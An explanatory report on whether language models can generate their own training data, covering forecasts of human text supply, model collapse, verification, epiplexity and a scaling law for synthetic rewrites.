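# Whether AI systems can generate their own training data to accelerate progress

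## The question and the ideas it rests on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from data. For most of their history, people produced nearly all of that data, including web pages, books, computer code and graded answers, but models now produce part of it. Synthetic data is training data that comes from a model rather than from people or measurements of the world. One common type is the rewrite, a human-written document that a model has restated in another form. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, describe rewrites as "now a standard ingredient of pretraining corpora".

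Whether AI systems can speed up their own development by generating training data involves three questions. Can a model generate data that makes the next model better than it would otherwise have been? If so, does that data speed up AI progress, only keep it going when human text runs short, or help for a few rounds and then stop helping? And if developers paused for some years, would lacking the data they would have generated in that time hold them back when they started again?

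Answering yes to the question about usefulness doesn't settle the other two. Rewriting text takes extra computation. By Roberts and colleagues' accounting, training a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes about 6N arithmetic operations per token (a word or fragment of a word). Producing a rewritten token with a model of the same size takes about 4N more, so each rewritten token requires roughly two-thirds more computation than a human-written one. The extra computation may well be worthwhile, but a model trained on its predecessor's text is not necessarily ready any sooner.

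### Stages of training, and what counts as data in each

Developers start with pretraining. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. It repeats this trillions of times. The usual measure of success is the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token; lower is better. The data is plain text that nobody has to label. Ari Morcos, who runs the data company DatologyAI, said in WBUR's *What happens when you train your AI on AI-generated data?* that through most of the 2010s people had to label each example by hand, marking a picture as a cat or a dog, for instance, and a large dataset held about a million items. Once models could learn from unlabeled text, he said, datasets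 grew to trillions of tokens and the internet became the source of data.

Fine-tuning comes next and uses much the same arithmetic, but on examples of the behaviour the developer wants, typically a request paired with a good answer. These datasets are far smaller and cost far more per example, because somebody competent has to write or judge each one.

In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a task and a way of scoring attempts, but no example answer. The model makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in those that scored well. The scoring comes from a verifier, which is anything that checks a model's output, such as a unit test for a program, a proof checker, a person or another model. A simulated setting that bundles tasks with automatic scoring is called an environment. The data here consists of the tasks, the verifier and the model's own attempts.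 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes recent reasoning models as having trained on millions of self-generated chains of reasoning in which a checker could verify each step. So in one sense the answer to this report's question is already yes, but people disagree about how far the practice extends beyond tasks that a machine can mark.

### Three routes by which a model supplies data

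The most direct way for a model to generate training data is to write text. Yu and Xiong (2026) give a real example in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. Their generator took a web sentence saying that the Delphi method, a technique for pooling expert judgement, originated in the American military in the 1950s and 1960s, and turned it into a question about where the method came from, followed by a one-line answer. This added no new facts, but it put the existing one in a form closer to how someone might ask for it. Yu and Xiong reward their generator for staying faithful to the source. Some other developers let the rewriting model improve a poor document by drawing on what it already knows, so the result is partly a copy of that model's knowledge. Training one model on another's outputs in this way is called distillation, and it matters a good deal for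 the argument whether the teacher model is stronger than the student or only its equal.

A model can also set tasks and solve them. Suppose it writes a programming exercise (given a list of train departures, return the longest gap between two consecutive trains) together with a few test cases. It then writes twenty programs to solve the exercise, a computer runs them, and three pass the tests. Training on those three teaches the model something it could previously do only some of the time. But the model also wrote the test cases, and if it got the expected answers wrong, training will reward wrong programs. Games don't have this problem, because the rules determine who won. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned through self-play, meaning it played against copies of itself.

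The last route is to collect usage logs, which record what users ask, what the model answers or does, and how users respond. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to draft a refund claim, see that the draft mentions a thirty-day deadline, and reply that the shop cut it to fourteen days in March. The exchange now contains a fact that rewriting old web pages could not have produced, plus a sign that the first draft was wrong. Such logs are not synthetic data in the strict sense, since a person supplied the valuable part, but they would not exist without a deployed model.

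### Why the question arose: forecasts of the supply of human text

Interest in machine-made data grew out of a worry about running short of the human kind. Under the scaling rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a developer who wants the best model for a given amount of computation should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Since computation C is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, the ideal number of tokens D works out at

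D = √(20C / 6).

Demand for text therefore grows with the square root of computation. A hundredfold increase in computation calls for ten times as much text.

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, compared this demand with the supply. They predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 (both of their median dates fell in 2024) and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They called their own assumptions unrealistic because the projection left out synthetic data and major gains in data efficiency. They put only about a 20% chance on a data shortage significantly slowing the growth of training runs by 2040.

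In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues revised the date they had given two years earlier. They estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. The median year was 2028, when they expected a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. By the formula above, that run would need about 400 trillion tokens. They projected that developers who train small models on extra text, which makes the models cheaper to operate, would use up the stock earlier, in 2027 with fivefold overtraining.

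The shift came almost entirely from new findings about which text is usable, rather than from new writing. The 2022 estimate had counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, much of it books and scientific papers. Later experiments by other groups indicated that carefully filtered web pages could work as well as curated text, which multiplied the estimated stock by five. Other experiments showed that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm, which multiplied it by another two to five. Forecasts of this sort therefore depend heavily on what counts as usable text, which in turn depends on filtering and training techniques.

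Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was optimistic when he spoke at an investment conference in May 2023, between the two forecasts. In remarks that WBUR later replayed, he thought things should be all right once models got past a "synthetic data event horizon", the point at which a model is "smart enough to make good synthetic data". He offered no test for telling when a model had passed it.

AI-generated training data is attractive because models can produce text on a scale that would be very expensive to get from people. In the full version of their 2024 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. By one report, OpenAI's models were already producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year, as a by-product of ordinary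 business. Models can therefore produce enough text, but Villalobos and colleagues judged the evidence on its usefulness for training to be mixed. They found it promising where a machine can check the output, as in mathematics, programming and games, and doubtful elsewhere, partly because of model collapse, the loss of diversity and accuracy when models train over generations on earlier models' output.

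### The supply in 2026

The forecast window has now opened, and researchers mostly write as though the shortage has arrived or soon will. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. Under the square-root rule, developers would need to double their text every year to keep up with that growth in computation. Yu and Xiong say that data is replacing computation as the limit on frontier pretraining, and they expect a typical developer in the next generation to have a tenth of the text that the scaling rule calls for. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise expect developers to make repeated passes over a fixed body of text.

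This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since all of these works cite the Epoch AI forecasts for the claim. Published estimates of the stock also differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text and says that training sets are approaching that limit. That is a thirtieth of the 2024 estimate, and close to the 2022 estimate that Villalobos and his co-authors later revised. Ten trillion is hard to treat as a ceiling, because Meta's Llama 3 was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, though surely not all of that was high-quality text. Outsiders cannot settle the matter by looking at the largest models, because their developers often don't disclose dataset sizes, as with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

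Developers who run short of text can train on the same text repeatedly, but the usual finding, which Yu and Xiong cite, is that the gains shrink after about four passes. Xu and colleagues trained models of several sizes, up to 1.4 billion parameters, on small fixed collections of text, and found that the penalty for having too little distinct text grew with model size. If that holds for frontier models, which are far larger, a shortage will do the most harm to the models that matter most for progress. Morcos agrees that developers have used up most of the public internet, but he believes that better selection and ordering of existing text could still bring hundredfold improvements. He may be right, though his company has an interest in the claim being true.

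In *A Stargate for Data*, an essay that argues for data collection on the scale of today's chip-buying, willdepue says that developers are running out of text and also of hard mathematics and coding tasks that a machine can grade, which reinforcement learning relies on. willdepue estimates that spending on outside data vendors is roughly $7 billion a year and expects it to be more than ten times that by 2030. These are one commentator's figures, but buyers who spend on that scale evidently don't think that models can yet make all the data they need.

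In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from web crawls between 2019 and August 2026, ran detectors for machine-written text and corrected for the detectors' known errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages now contain text that a model wrote or edited, and that the share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before. The rise is steepest on small sites with few links. In the least connected tier, 27.5% of pages contain such text, compared with 11.6% in the best connected tier. These figures are shares of pages rather than tokens, and they include pages that a person wrote and a model only edited, so they don't give the machine-written share of a training set. Still, a developer who gathers new web text today also collects other models' output, unlabelled and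 unchecked, which is different from synthetic data made on purpose. Roberts and colleagues avoided most of it in their experiments by using only pages crawled before 2023, but a commercial model trained that way would lack information about several years of events.

### The data loop and the pause claim

Over successive models, the three routes form a cycle called the data loop, in which a better model makes or elicits better data, and that data trains a better model. A stronger model may write cleaner rewrites, set harder exercises and check them more reliably, and attract users who bring it harder problems. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), describes a stricter version in which the model acquires data, selects the useful part, trains on it and refines its answers, while automatic evaluation guides the next round. This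 version has to run without continuous human supervision, which leaves little room for the user who corrects a refund letter. The data loop in the wider sense includes that user, along with any engineers who decide what to keep. The definition doesn't specify how much each turn of the loop adds, so the gains could grow from one model to the next, hold steady, or shrink towards nothing.

The pause claim is that if developers paused training more capable models and later resumed, AI would soon catch up to roughly where it would have been without the pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists AI systems generating data, or helping people generate it, among the feedback loops that make a full catch-up less likely.

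## Theory: what a model can learn from its own output

The strongest objection to the data loop is a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. It concerns mutual information, written I(X; W), which is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces one's uncertainty about W. Let W be the facts of the world, X the text that people have written about it, and Y whatever a model writes after training on X. If W can affect Y only through X, then

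I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

Y carries no more information about the world, W, than X did, however X is processed. Random sampling doesn't help, because the random numbers are independent of W. Training on X and Y together doesn't help either, since the pair carries exactly as much information about W as X alone. For example, if nothing in the training set bears on a village's population, a model can write a million documents about the village, and a successor trained on them will still have to guess the figure. A training loop that runs only on its own output cannot gain contingent information, meaning facts that somebody has to observe, such as the village's population.

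The inequality sets only an upper limit on what a model can learn from X. Real models fall short of that limit, so a rearranged version of X may teach a model something it would have missed by training on X alone. Mutual information also ignores the computation needed to extract information. A text that contains the number 8,633 already fixes its prime factors, 89 and 97, so a second text that states them adds zero bits, though it saves the reader some trial division. For a number hundreds of digits long, it could save more work than any computer can do. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace the apparent conflict between the inequality and the success of synthetic data to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computation.

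The theorem also assumes that W affects Y only through X. This assumption fails when someone runs the model's program, corrects its letter or supplies a teacher model trained on other text. The limit is then the information in all the inputs, including the test result, the correction and the teacher's training data. How much a model can learn about the world from such a loop therefore depends on which outside sources feed into it and how much information they add.

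### How a closed loop loses information

A model trained repeatedly on its own output, with no outside information, gets worse. A normal (Gaussian) distribution is a simple example because it has only a mean and a variance. We start from the true distribution, with variance σ₀². For each new generation, we draw n numbers from the previous one and fit a new mean and variance by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make those numbers most probable. The fitted mean is the average of the numbers, and the fitted variance is their average squared distance from that average.

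A sample lies closer to its own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance comes out slightly too small. In expectation it shrinks by the same factor every time:

E[σ² after t generations] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ₀².

With n = 100, each generation loses an average of 1% of the variance, so after 100 generations the average left is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A typical run keeps only about 13%, and the average is higher because a few runs happen to stay wide. Each refit also moves the model's mean by a random step, and after 100 generations it typically lies about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from where it began. The final model is too narrow and centred in the wrong place, and its own output would not reveal either fault.

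The textbook correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, keeps the expected variance constant. In a typical run, the variance still shrinks to about 37% of its original value after 100 generations, because the errors multiply and a product of random factors that average 1 tends to drift towards zero.

Larger samples slow this process enormously. With n at one million, 100 generations remove about 0.01% of the variance, so developers who train on trillions of tokens probably don't need to worry about losing common patterns. Rare patterns are still at risk because their survival depends on how many examples of them the corpus contains, which can be few even in a large corpus. A fact that appears in one document in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from the next corpus of a million documents, and if the model reproduces only what its corpus held, the fact never comes back.

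Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made this pattern famous with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in July 2024. They found that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects, in which the tails of the original distribution disappear. They reported this in language models, variational autoencoders (a type of image generator) and mixtures of Gaussians. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the effect mainly to progressive loss of information about the real data, as one would expect from the data processing inequality. In the experiments, however, each generation learned from a fixed number of samples that all came from the model before it. The result is now mostly of historical interest, as a description of what happens when developers discard the human text and don't check the model output.

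### Keeping the human data

The best-known reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), responded to a 2023 preprint of the *Nature* article and came out before the article itself. It examines what happens if each generation's output is added to the old data instead of replacing it. It solves this case exactly for linear regression, where the model predicts a number y as a weighted sum of d inputs plus noise of variance σ². The first model learns its weights from T real examples, then generates T new values of y, with fresh noise, for the next model to learn from, and so on.

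If every batch replaces the last, each generation adds its own noise to the errors it inherited, and after n generations the test error is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n.

If the batches accumulate, batch i makes up 1/i of the pool when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the fitted weights 1/i as much as it would alone, and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... replaces the multiplier n and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

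Part of the benefit comes from having more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered an intermediate case, in which the training set grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. The error then grows slowly but without limit, with the logarithm of the number of generations. The table gives the error under each policy as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Generations | Replace the data | Larger set, all from the latest model | Accumulate |
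|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

They tested the idea on language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic. The loss rose with every generation under replacement, but stayed level or fell under accumulation. Some of that fall may reflect longer training, since a larger pool meant more training steps. A model of molecular shapes also held steady under accumulation for eight generations. The error of an image model trained on faces still rose slowly under accumulation, and its faces kept broad features such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

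Accumulation therefore prevents collapse, but in the regression it still makes the model worse. After a hundred generations of accumulated synthetic data, the error is 63% higher than at the start, whereas the same amount of real data would have cut it to about a hundredth of its starting value. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also reports that too much accumulated synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained purely on real data.

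### The conditions that later work found

In practice, new human text keeps arriving, mixed with machine text that isn't labelled as such. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) at Google Research analysed this case in *Learning from Synthetic Data*. In their simplest problem, the learner estimates an average. In each round, a share α of the new data comes from the learner's own previous estimate and the rest is real data, and the learner weights everything it has seen equally. While α is at most one half, the error falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds, just as it would with clean data. Above one half, it falls more slowly, roughly as 1/t raised to the power 2(1 − α). At 90% synthetic data the learner still doesn't collapse, but reducing its error tenfold would take something like 100,000 rounds, compared with ten when the data is clean.

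Visokay and colleagues estimate that well under half of web pages contain machine text, but at its recent rate of growth the share would pass one half in a little over three years. The comparison is loose because a web page is not an estimate of an average, but it suggests that the proportion of machine text is worth watching even if developers never discard anything.

Classification can go wrong more seriously. Amin and colleagues constructed a simple problem in which a model must find the point on a line that separates two classes. Ordinary training, which picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the pooled data, stalls once more than half of each round's labels come from earlier models. They also found algorithms that keep learning at any level of contamination, although their proof ignores how much computation those algorithms need. The stall is therefore partly due to the training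 method, and a developer who knew which examples to trust more could avoid it.

Other conditions concern sample size and data selection. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) extended the reassuring result about accumulation to a broad class of models, but their main theorem requires the samples to grow with the number of rounds, as Amin and colleagues observe. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines a step that often comes before training in fields such as genomics, in which a statistician selects the variables that seem relevant. When earlier models supply the labels, the ranking of variables drifts, and if a relevant variable drops out at this step, no later model can use it. Accumulation prevents this only if the pooled labels still rank the relevant variables above the irrelevant ones, because more data cannot correct a ranking that is wrong on average.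 Developers who let a model decide which documents to keep may run a similar risk, though Zhang and Chen did not study language models.

Models from different developers also learn from one another's output through the web. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represented this kind of network as a graph, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. Sources that never change, such as a supply of natural data, count as stable. They proved that a model's error stays under control if there is a path from a stable source to every model upstream of it. A model that learns partly from natural data and partly from another model with no such path can still collapse, because it keeps learning the other model's errors. A developer that curates its data carefully is therefore not fully protected from text generated by a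 careless developer's model.

### Verification as outside information

To improve over successive rounds, a loop needs something more than old data, and this usually comes from a verifier. In the earlier example, a model writes twenty programs for an exercise and three pass the tests. If a share q of the model's answers pass, keeping only those answers shifts the distribution it learns from by log₂(1/q) bits, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With three passes in twenty, the shift is 2.7 bits for each program kept. If 99% of the answers pass, the shift is about a hundredth of a bit, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from the exercise. If one in a million passes, the shift is about 20 bits, but the model needs about a million attempts to produce one passing answer. A verifier is therefore most useful on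 tasks that the model gets right some of the time.

Whether those bits amount to new knowledge of the world depends on where the verdict comes from. A chemist who runs a reaction the model proposed, or a user who replies that the deadline is now fourteen days, supplies an observation that was not in the training data. A proof checker adds no observation, because its verdict follows from axioms the model has already seen. The verdict would therefore give no information to a reader with unlimited computation, but it gives a real model a result that the model could not reliably work out. A model that marks its own answers without help gets no information from outside.

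Verification is attractive because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes a few minutes of trial and error, whereas multiplying 89 by 97 to check them takes seconds, and the difference grows rapidly with the length of the number. Cryptography depends on an extreme version of this, the one-way function. Anyone can quickly compute the function to check a proposed input, but a fast algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives a specified output. Mathematicians have not proved that one-way functions exist.

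Such extreme cases are useless for training because no attempt would ever pass. Useful tasks are ones the model sometimes solves and whose solutions are easy to check, such as a proof that a model finds once in fifty attempts and a checker confirms in a second. For many tasks, though, checking an answer is only slightly easier than producing one, or is even harder. Deciding whether business advice was sound may take years, and showing that a program has no security flaw can be harder than writing the program.

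### Sharpening, or the model as its own verifier

A model may judge answers better than it produces them, even without an external verifier. The generation-verification gap is the improvement in quality when the model ranks or filters its own answers, compared with taking its first answer. Training on the selected answers can then teach the model to give the better answer on its first attempt. This is called sharpening because it concentrates the model's probability on answers it already favours.

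Suppose a model gives the right answer to a sum 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over six different wrong answers. The right answer is the most common one, so a majority vote over many attempts will nearly always find it. Sharpening has a similar effect on the model's probabilities. Raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling them to add up to one lifts the right answer from 40% to about 98%. This adds no outside information, but training the model to match the sharpened probabilities lets it usually give in one attempt the answer it could already find by voting.

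Now suppose that the model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% and another wrong answer 20%. The same operation cuts the right answer to about 11% and raises the more common wrong answer to 87%. Sharpening therefore helps when errors are scattered and hurts when they are systematic, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the model's votes alone. It also stops having any effect once nearly all the probability is on one answer. The narrowing resembles model collapse, except that it moves towards answers the model has some basis for favouring.

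### Where an imperfect verifier leads

Real verifiers make mistakes, and recent theorems describe the effects of those mistakes over many rounds. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a verifier to the linear regression setting. The verifier has its own best guess at the true weights, called its knowledge center. It accepts a synthetic example only if the example's y value is close enough to the one those weights would give. The model receives only the accepted examples, not the verifier's weights. The verifier's bias is the distance between its knowledge center and the true weights.

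In a single round, filtering out highly implausible examples reduces the random error the model inherited from its small set of real data. Filtering also pulls the model towards the verifier's judgments, which adds systematic error if those judgments are wrong. The model improves when filtering removes more error than it adds and leaves enough examples to average out the noise of generating them. A moderately good verifier can therefore make a limited supply of real data more useful.

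Yi and colleagues proved that each round moves the model a fixed fraction of the way towards the verifier's knowledge center, give or take some noise. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the noise dies away over many rounds and the model converges to that center. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change where the model ends up. If the verifier is unbiased, the model converges to the truth. If the verifier has a small bias, which Yi and colleagues regard as the realistic case, the model improves for some rounds and then levels off or gets worse. With a large bias the model ends up worse than it began, so the process improves the model in the long run only if the verifier's error is smaller than the model's initial error.

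They tested this on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on its own output, keeping the 10% of images that a verifier rated most realistic. On a standard score of image quality, where lower is better, the generator reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of one trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, its images got much worse. But this verifier had been trained on those 60,000 images, so the generator was recovering information already in the verifier. With less-trained verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or even got worse.

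A test on news summaries has the same feature. Yi and colleagues had a language model of 135 million parameters summarise articles, kept the one-eighth of its summaries that overlapped most with human-written ones, and retrained it on those. The model's scores rose over the early rounds and then levelled off, while the scores of a version retrained on unfiltered summaries stayed near where they started. Both experiments show that a model can gain outside knowledge through a verifier's judgments, but neither shows a model going beyond the knowledge available to its verifier.

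Even a perfect verifier can make a model less accurate if it is too strict. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) studied a verifier that knows the true answer and accepts an example exactly when the example's error is below a threshold. They found that when training updates only some of the model's weights, as in fine-tuning methods that use less compute, the model's error first falls and then rises as the threshold tightens. A stricter threshold leaves fewer examples to train on, and eventually this shortage raises the model's error more than the remaining examples' greater accuracy lowers it.

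They also found that some randomness in the model's answers helps. If the model always gives its best guess, the verifier has no alternatives to choose from and accepts only examples the model already predicted well, so retraining on them teaches it little. When the answers vary, some are closer to the truth than the best guess, and the verifier can select those. If the threshold is small relative to the variation and enough examples survive, the error left over from the original training shrinks by a constant factor in every round. If the threshold is large, the error cannot fall quickly. Sharpening, by contrast, reduces the variation that later rounds depend on, so a loop that gains fast at first may have less to select from afterwards.

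All these theorems concern linear regression, where there is one true set of weights and a model's error is a single number, its distance from those weights. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that for language there may be no single "true model" to converge to. The general mechanism seems likely to carry over, since repeated selection by any fixed standard will favour whatever that standard rewards, including mistakes. The theorems also assume a fixed verifier, so they don't cover a loop in which the verifier improves along with the model. The outcome of such a loop depends on where the verifier's improvement comes from.

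### What computation can create

A model can learn from a proof checker, even though the checker only performs computation and uses no observations of the world. To explain this, Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure of information called epiplexity in January 2026. Epiplexity is the amount of structure in a body of data that an observer with limited computation can extract.

Their definition starts from data compression. Suppose one wants to send a dataset X to somebody in as few bits as possible. One way is to send a program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, followed by a code for the actual data, which takes log₂(1/P(X)) bits. A program that captures more of the patterns is longer but makes the code shorter. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimises the expected total,

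|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The epiplexity of X is |P*|, the length of the best program. The second term, evaluated at P*, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this observer. A page of random digits has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program does as well as any other. The same digit repeated a million times has little of either. For a neural network, a rough estimate of epiplexity is the area under the loss curve above its final level, so data scores highly if the model goes on learning from it for a long time.

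Computation can create information because the observer's time is limited. Finzi and colleagues proved this for pseudorandom generators, short programs that stretch a small random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from true randomness. The output contains only as much Shannon information as the seed, but nearly every bit of it is new to an observer with limited time.

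That kind of information is unlearnable noise. The evidence about structure is more experimental. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The models had to predict the row after 48 steps. They learned the pattern almost at once under one rule and made no progress under another. Under a third, rule 54, they kept improving as they received more computation, which indicates high epiplexity. The programs for the three rules are about equally short and take equally long to run, so the amount of computation spent on synthetic data is a poor guide to its value. Finzi and colleagues proved only that some datasets have epiplexity that grows with the logarithm of their size. They concede that this is very modest compared with what natural data seems to contain.

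Chess is a more familiar example. The rules fit on a page, and they determine the result of every position under perfect play. An observer with unlimited computation could find these results with a short program that searches every line to the end, and would learn nothing from a library of perfect games. No real computer can run that search. AlphaZero started with the rules and a learning procedure, played against itself for thousands of hours of processor time, and ended with megabytes of knowledge in its parameters about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. All of this knowledge followed from the rules, but no player with limited time could have had it until somebody did the computation. In this sense self-play creates information. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because AlphaZero learned nothing about the world beyond the rules it started with.

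Rearranging existing data can have a similar effect. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of human chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, which is easy to compute from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer which moves might have led to it. The second format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, the models that had learned from it were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage, but no better at chess puzzles. Both formats contained the same games, so the gain came entirely from the harder prediction task.

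Finzi and colleagues argue from their theory that synthetic data should be made by a process that is hard to reverse. By that rule, a formulaic rewording should add little because a reader can easily undo it, while the solution to a hard problem should add a good deal because it took a long search to find. They also stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, not whether that structure will help with a particular task. A model could absorb a great deal from self-play at chess and be no better at drafting a refund claim, though some structure, such as recursion, may be universal and carry over to other kinds of data.

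## Experiments with machine-written text in pretraining

A model with limited computation may learn more from several versions of a web page than from one, even though rewriting the page adds no new observations of the world. Experiments can measure how much more it learns and what the drawbacks are. Researchers train many small models on different mixtures of human and machine-written text and measure each model's loss on text kept out of training. They then fit a formula called a scaling law to the results and use it to forecast the loss of larger models.

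Roberts and colleagues published a scaling law for rewrites in October 2026. It covers a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens. A share R of those tokens are rewrites, and the rest come from a stock of T distinct human-written tokens. The law puts the model's loss at

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E(R) + F(R, D, T).

The first two terms are standard in scaling laws. They shrink as the model and the dataset grow, at rates that depend on constants fitted to the experiments.

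E(R) is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Such a model would reproduce its training mixture exactly, so E(R) depends on how closely the mixture resembles the test text. If the test text were just like the human text in training, any rewrites would spoil the match. Real tests also contain material that the human text covers poorly, and there rewrites can help. Roberts and colleagues therefore divide the test text into a part that human text covers better and a part that rewrites cover better, which leads to

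E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R).

Here λₙ and λₛ are the sizes of the two parts, and ρₙ and ρₛ measure how well the weaker source covers each. As rewrites replace human text, the λₙ term grows, while the λₛ term falls steeply at first and then slowly. With values fitted to a broad collection of test text, the remaining loss is lowest at about 33% rewrites, but 10% rewrites already gives roughly nine-tenths of the improvement.

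F is a penalty for repeating the human text. The number of passes over that text is (1 − R)D/T, and from the first pass onwards

F = P(1 − R)ˢ × ((1 − R)D/T − 1),

where P and s are again fitted constants. Before the first pass is complete, F is zero.

R doesn't appear in the first two terms, so under this law rewrites change the loss a model approaches but not how quickly it gets there. Roberts and colleagues call this their central modelling assumption. It roughly held when they checked it, with the best number of training tokens shifting by at most a fifth between one share of rewrites and another.

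### The price of a rewrite

The law is useful for planning only if the budget includes the cost of generating the rewrites. That is the 4N operations per token mentioned earlier, half for reading the source and half for writing the new version. With a rewriter of Nᵣ parameters, the total cost is

6ND + 4NᵣRD.

If the rewriter is as large as the student and 30% of the training tokens are rewrites, the second term is 1.2ND, so generation adds 20% to the training compute. The formula counts all the generation compute toward one model, although a developer could use the same rewrites to train several.

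Roberts and colleagues first studied a setting in which human text is plentiful and computation is scarce. Their human text came from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, had rewritten these pages as mathematical expositions, tables, tutorials and lists of questions and answers. The researchers trained models with eleven shares of rewrites at a range of small compute budgets and used the fitted law to find the best share for each budget. The best share was under 10% for 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and 32% for 10²².

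Under the fitted law, the best share of rewrites would be about 33% at every budget if making them took no compute, so the law doesn't support the idea that larger models benefit more from rewrites. The best share is lower on small budgets because the rewriter then uses more compute relative to the student. At 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, the optimal student has about 290 million parameters. The rewriter is nearly six times as large, and using it to make 30% of the training text would more than double the compute needed. At 10²² operations, the student has 22 billion parameters, and the same rewriter adds less than 2%. For developers who scale up the rewriter along with the student, the extra compute stays at 20%.

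The researchers then trained four models of 22 billion parameters on about 74 billion tokens each, with 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewrites. The model with 32% did best, as the law had predicted from runs that used at most 1/33 of the computation. Its loss was within 1.1% of the prediction. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode one byte of the test text.

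| Test text | Human text only | 32% rewrites | The rewriter itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| General web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Posts from 100 Reddit forums | 1.089 | 1.022 | 1.001 |
| Code in 100 programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |

The gain is very uneven. Programming languages account for a third of the improvement in the average, and on ordinary web pages the rewrites made no difference. In separate tests on mathematics and code, the best training text was all rewrites. Replacing all the human text with rewrites cut the loss on code from 1.04 to 0.53. SmolLM2 had trained on large collections of mathematics and code, which FineWeb-Edu mostly lacks, so a good part of this gain is probably distillation. However, across the 16 sources, the best share of rewrites had no relation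 to how strong the rewriter was on each source, which is evidence against distillation. The best share tended to be higher where a model trained on human text did badly, though with so few sources that pattern is weak.

Roberts and colleagues stress that the model trained with 32% rewrites beat its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, using a tenth of the rewriter's training computation. This shows that a student model can surpass its rewriter. But the model trained on human text alone also beat the rewriter on six of those ten sources, so the rewrites can account for only the other four wins.

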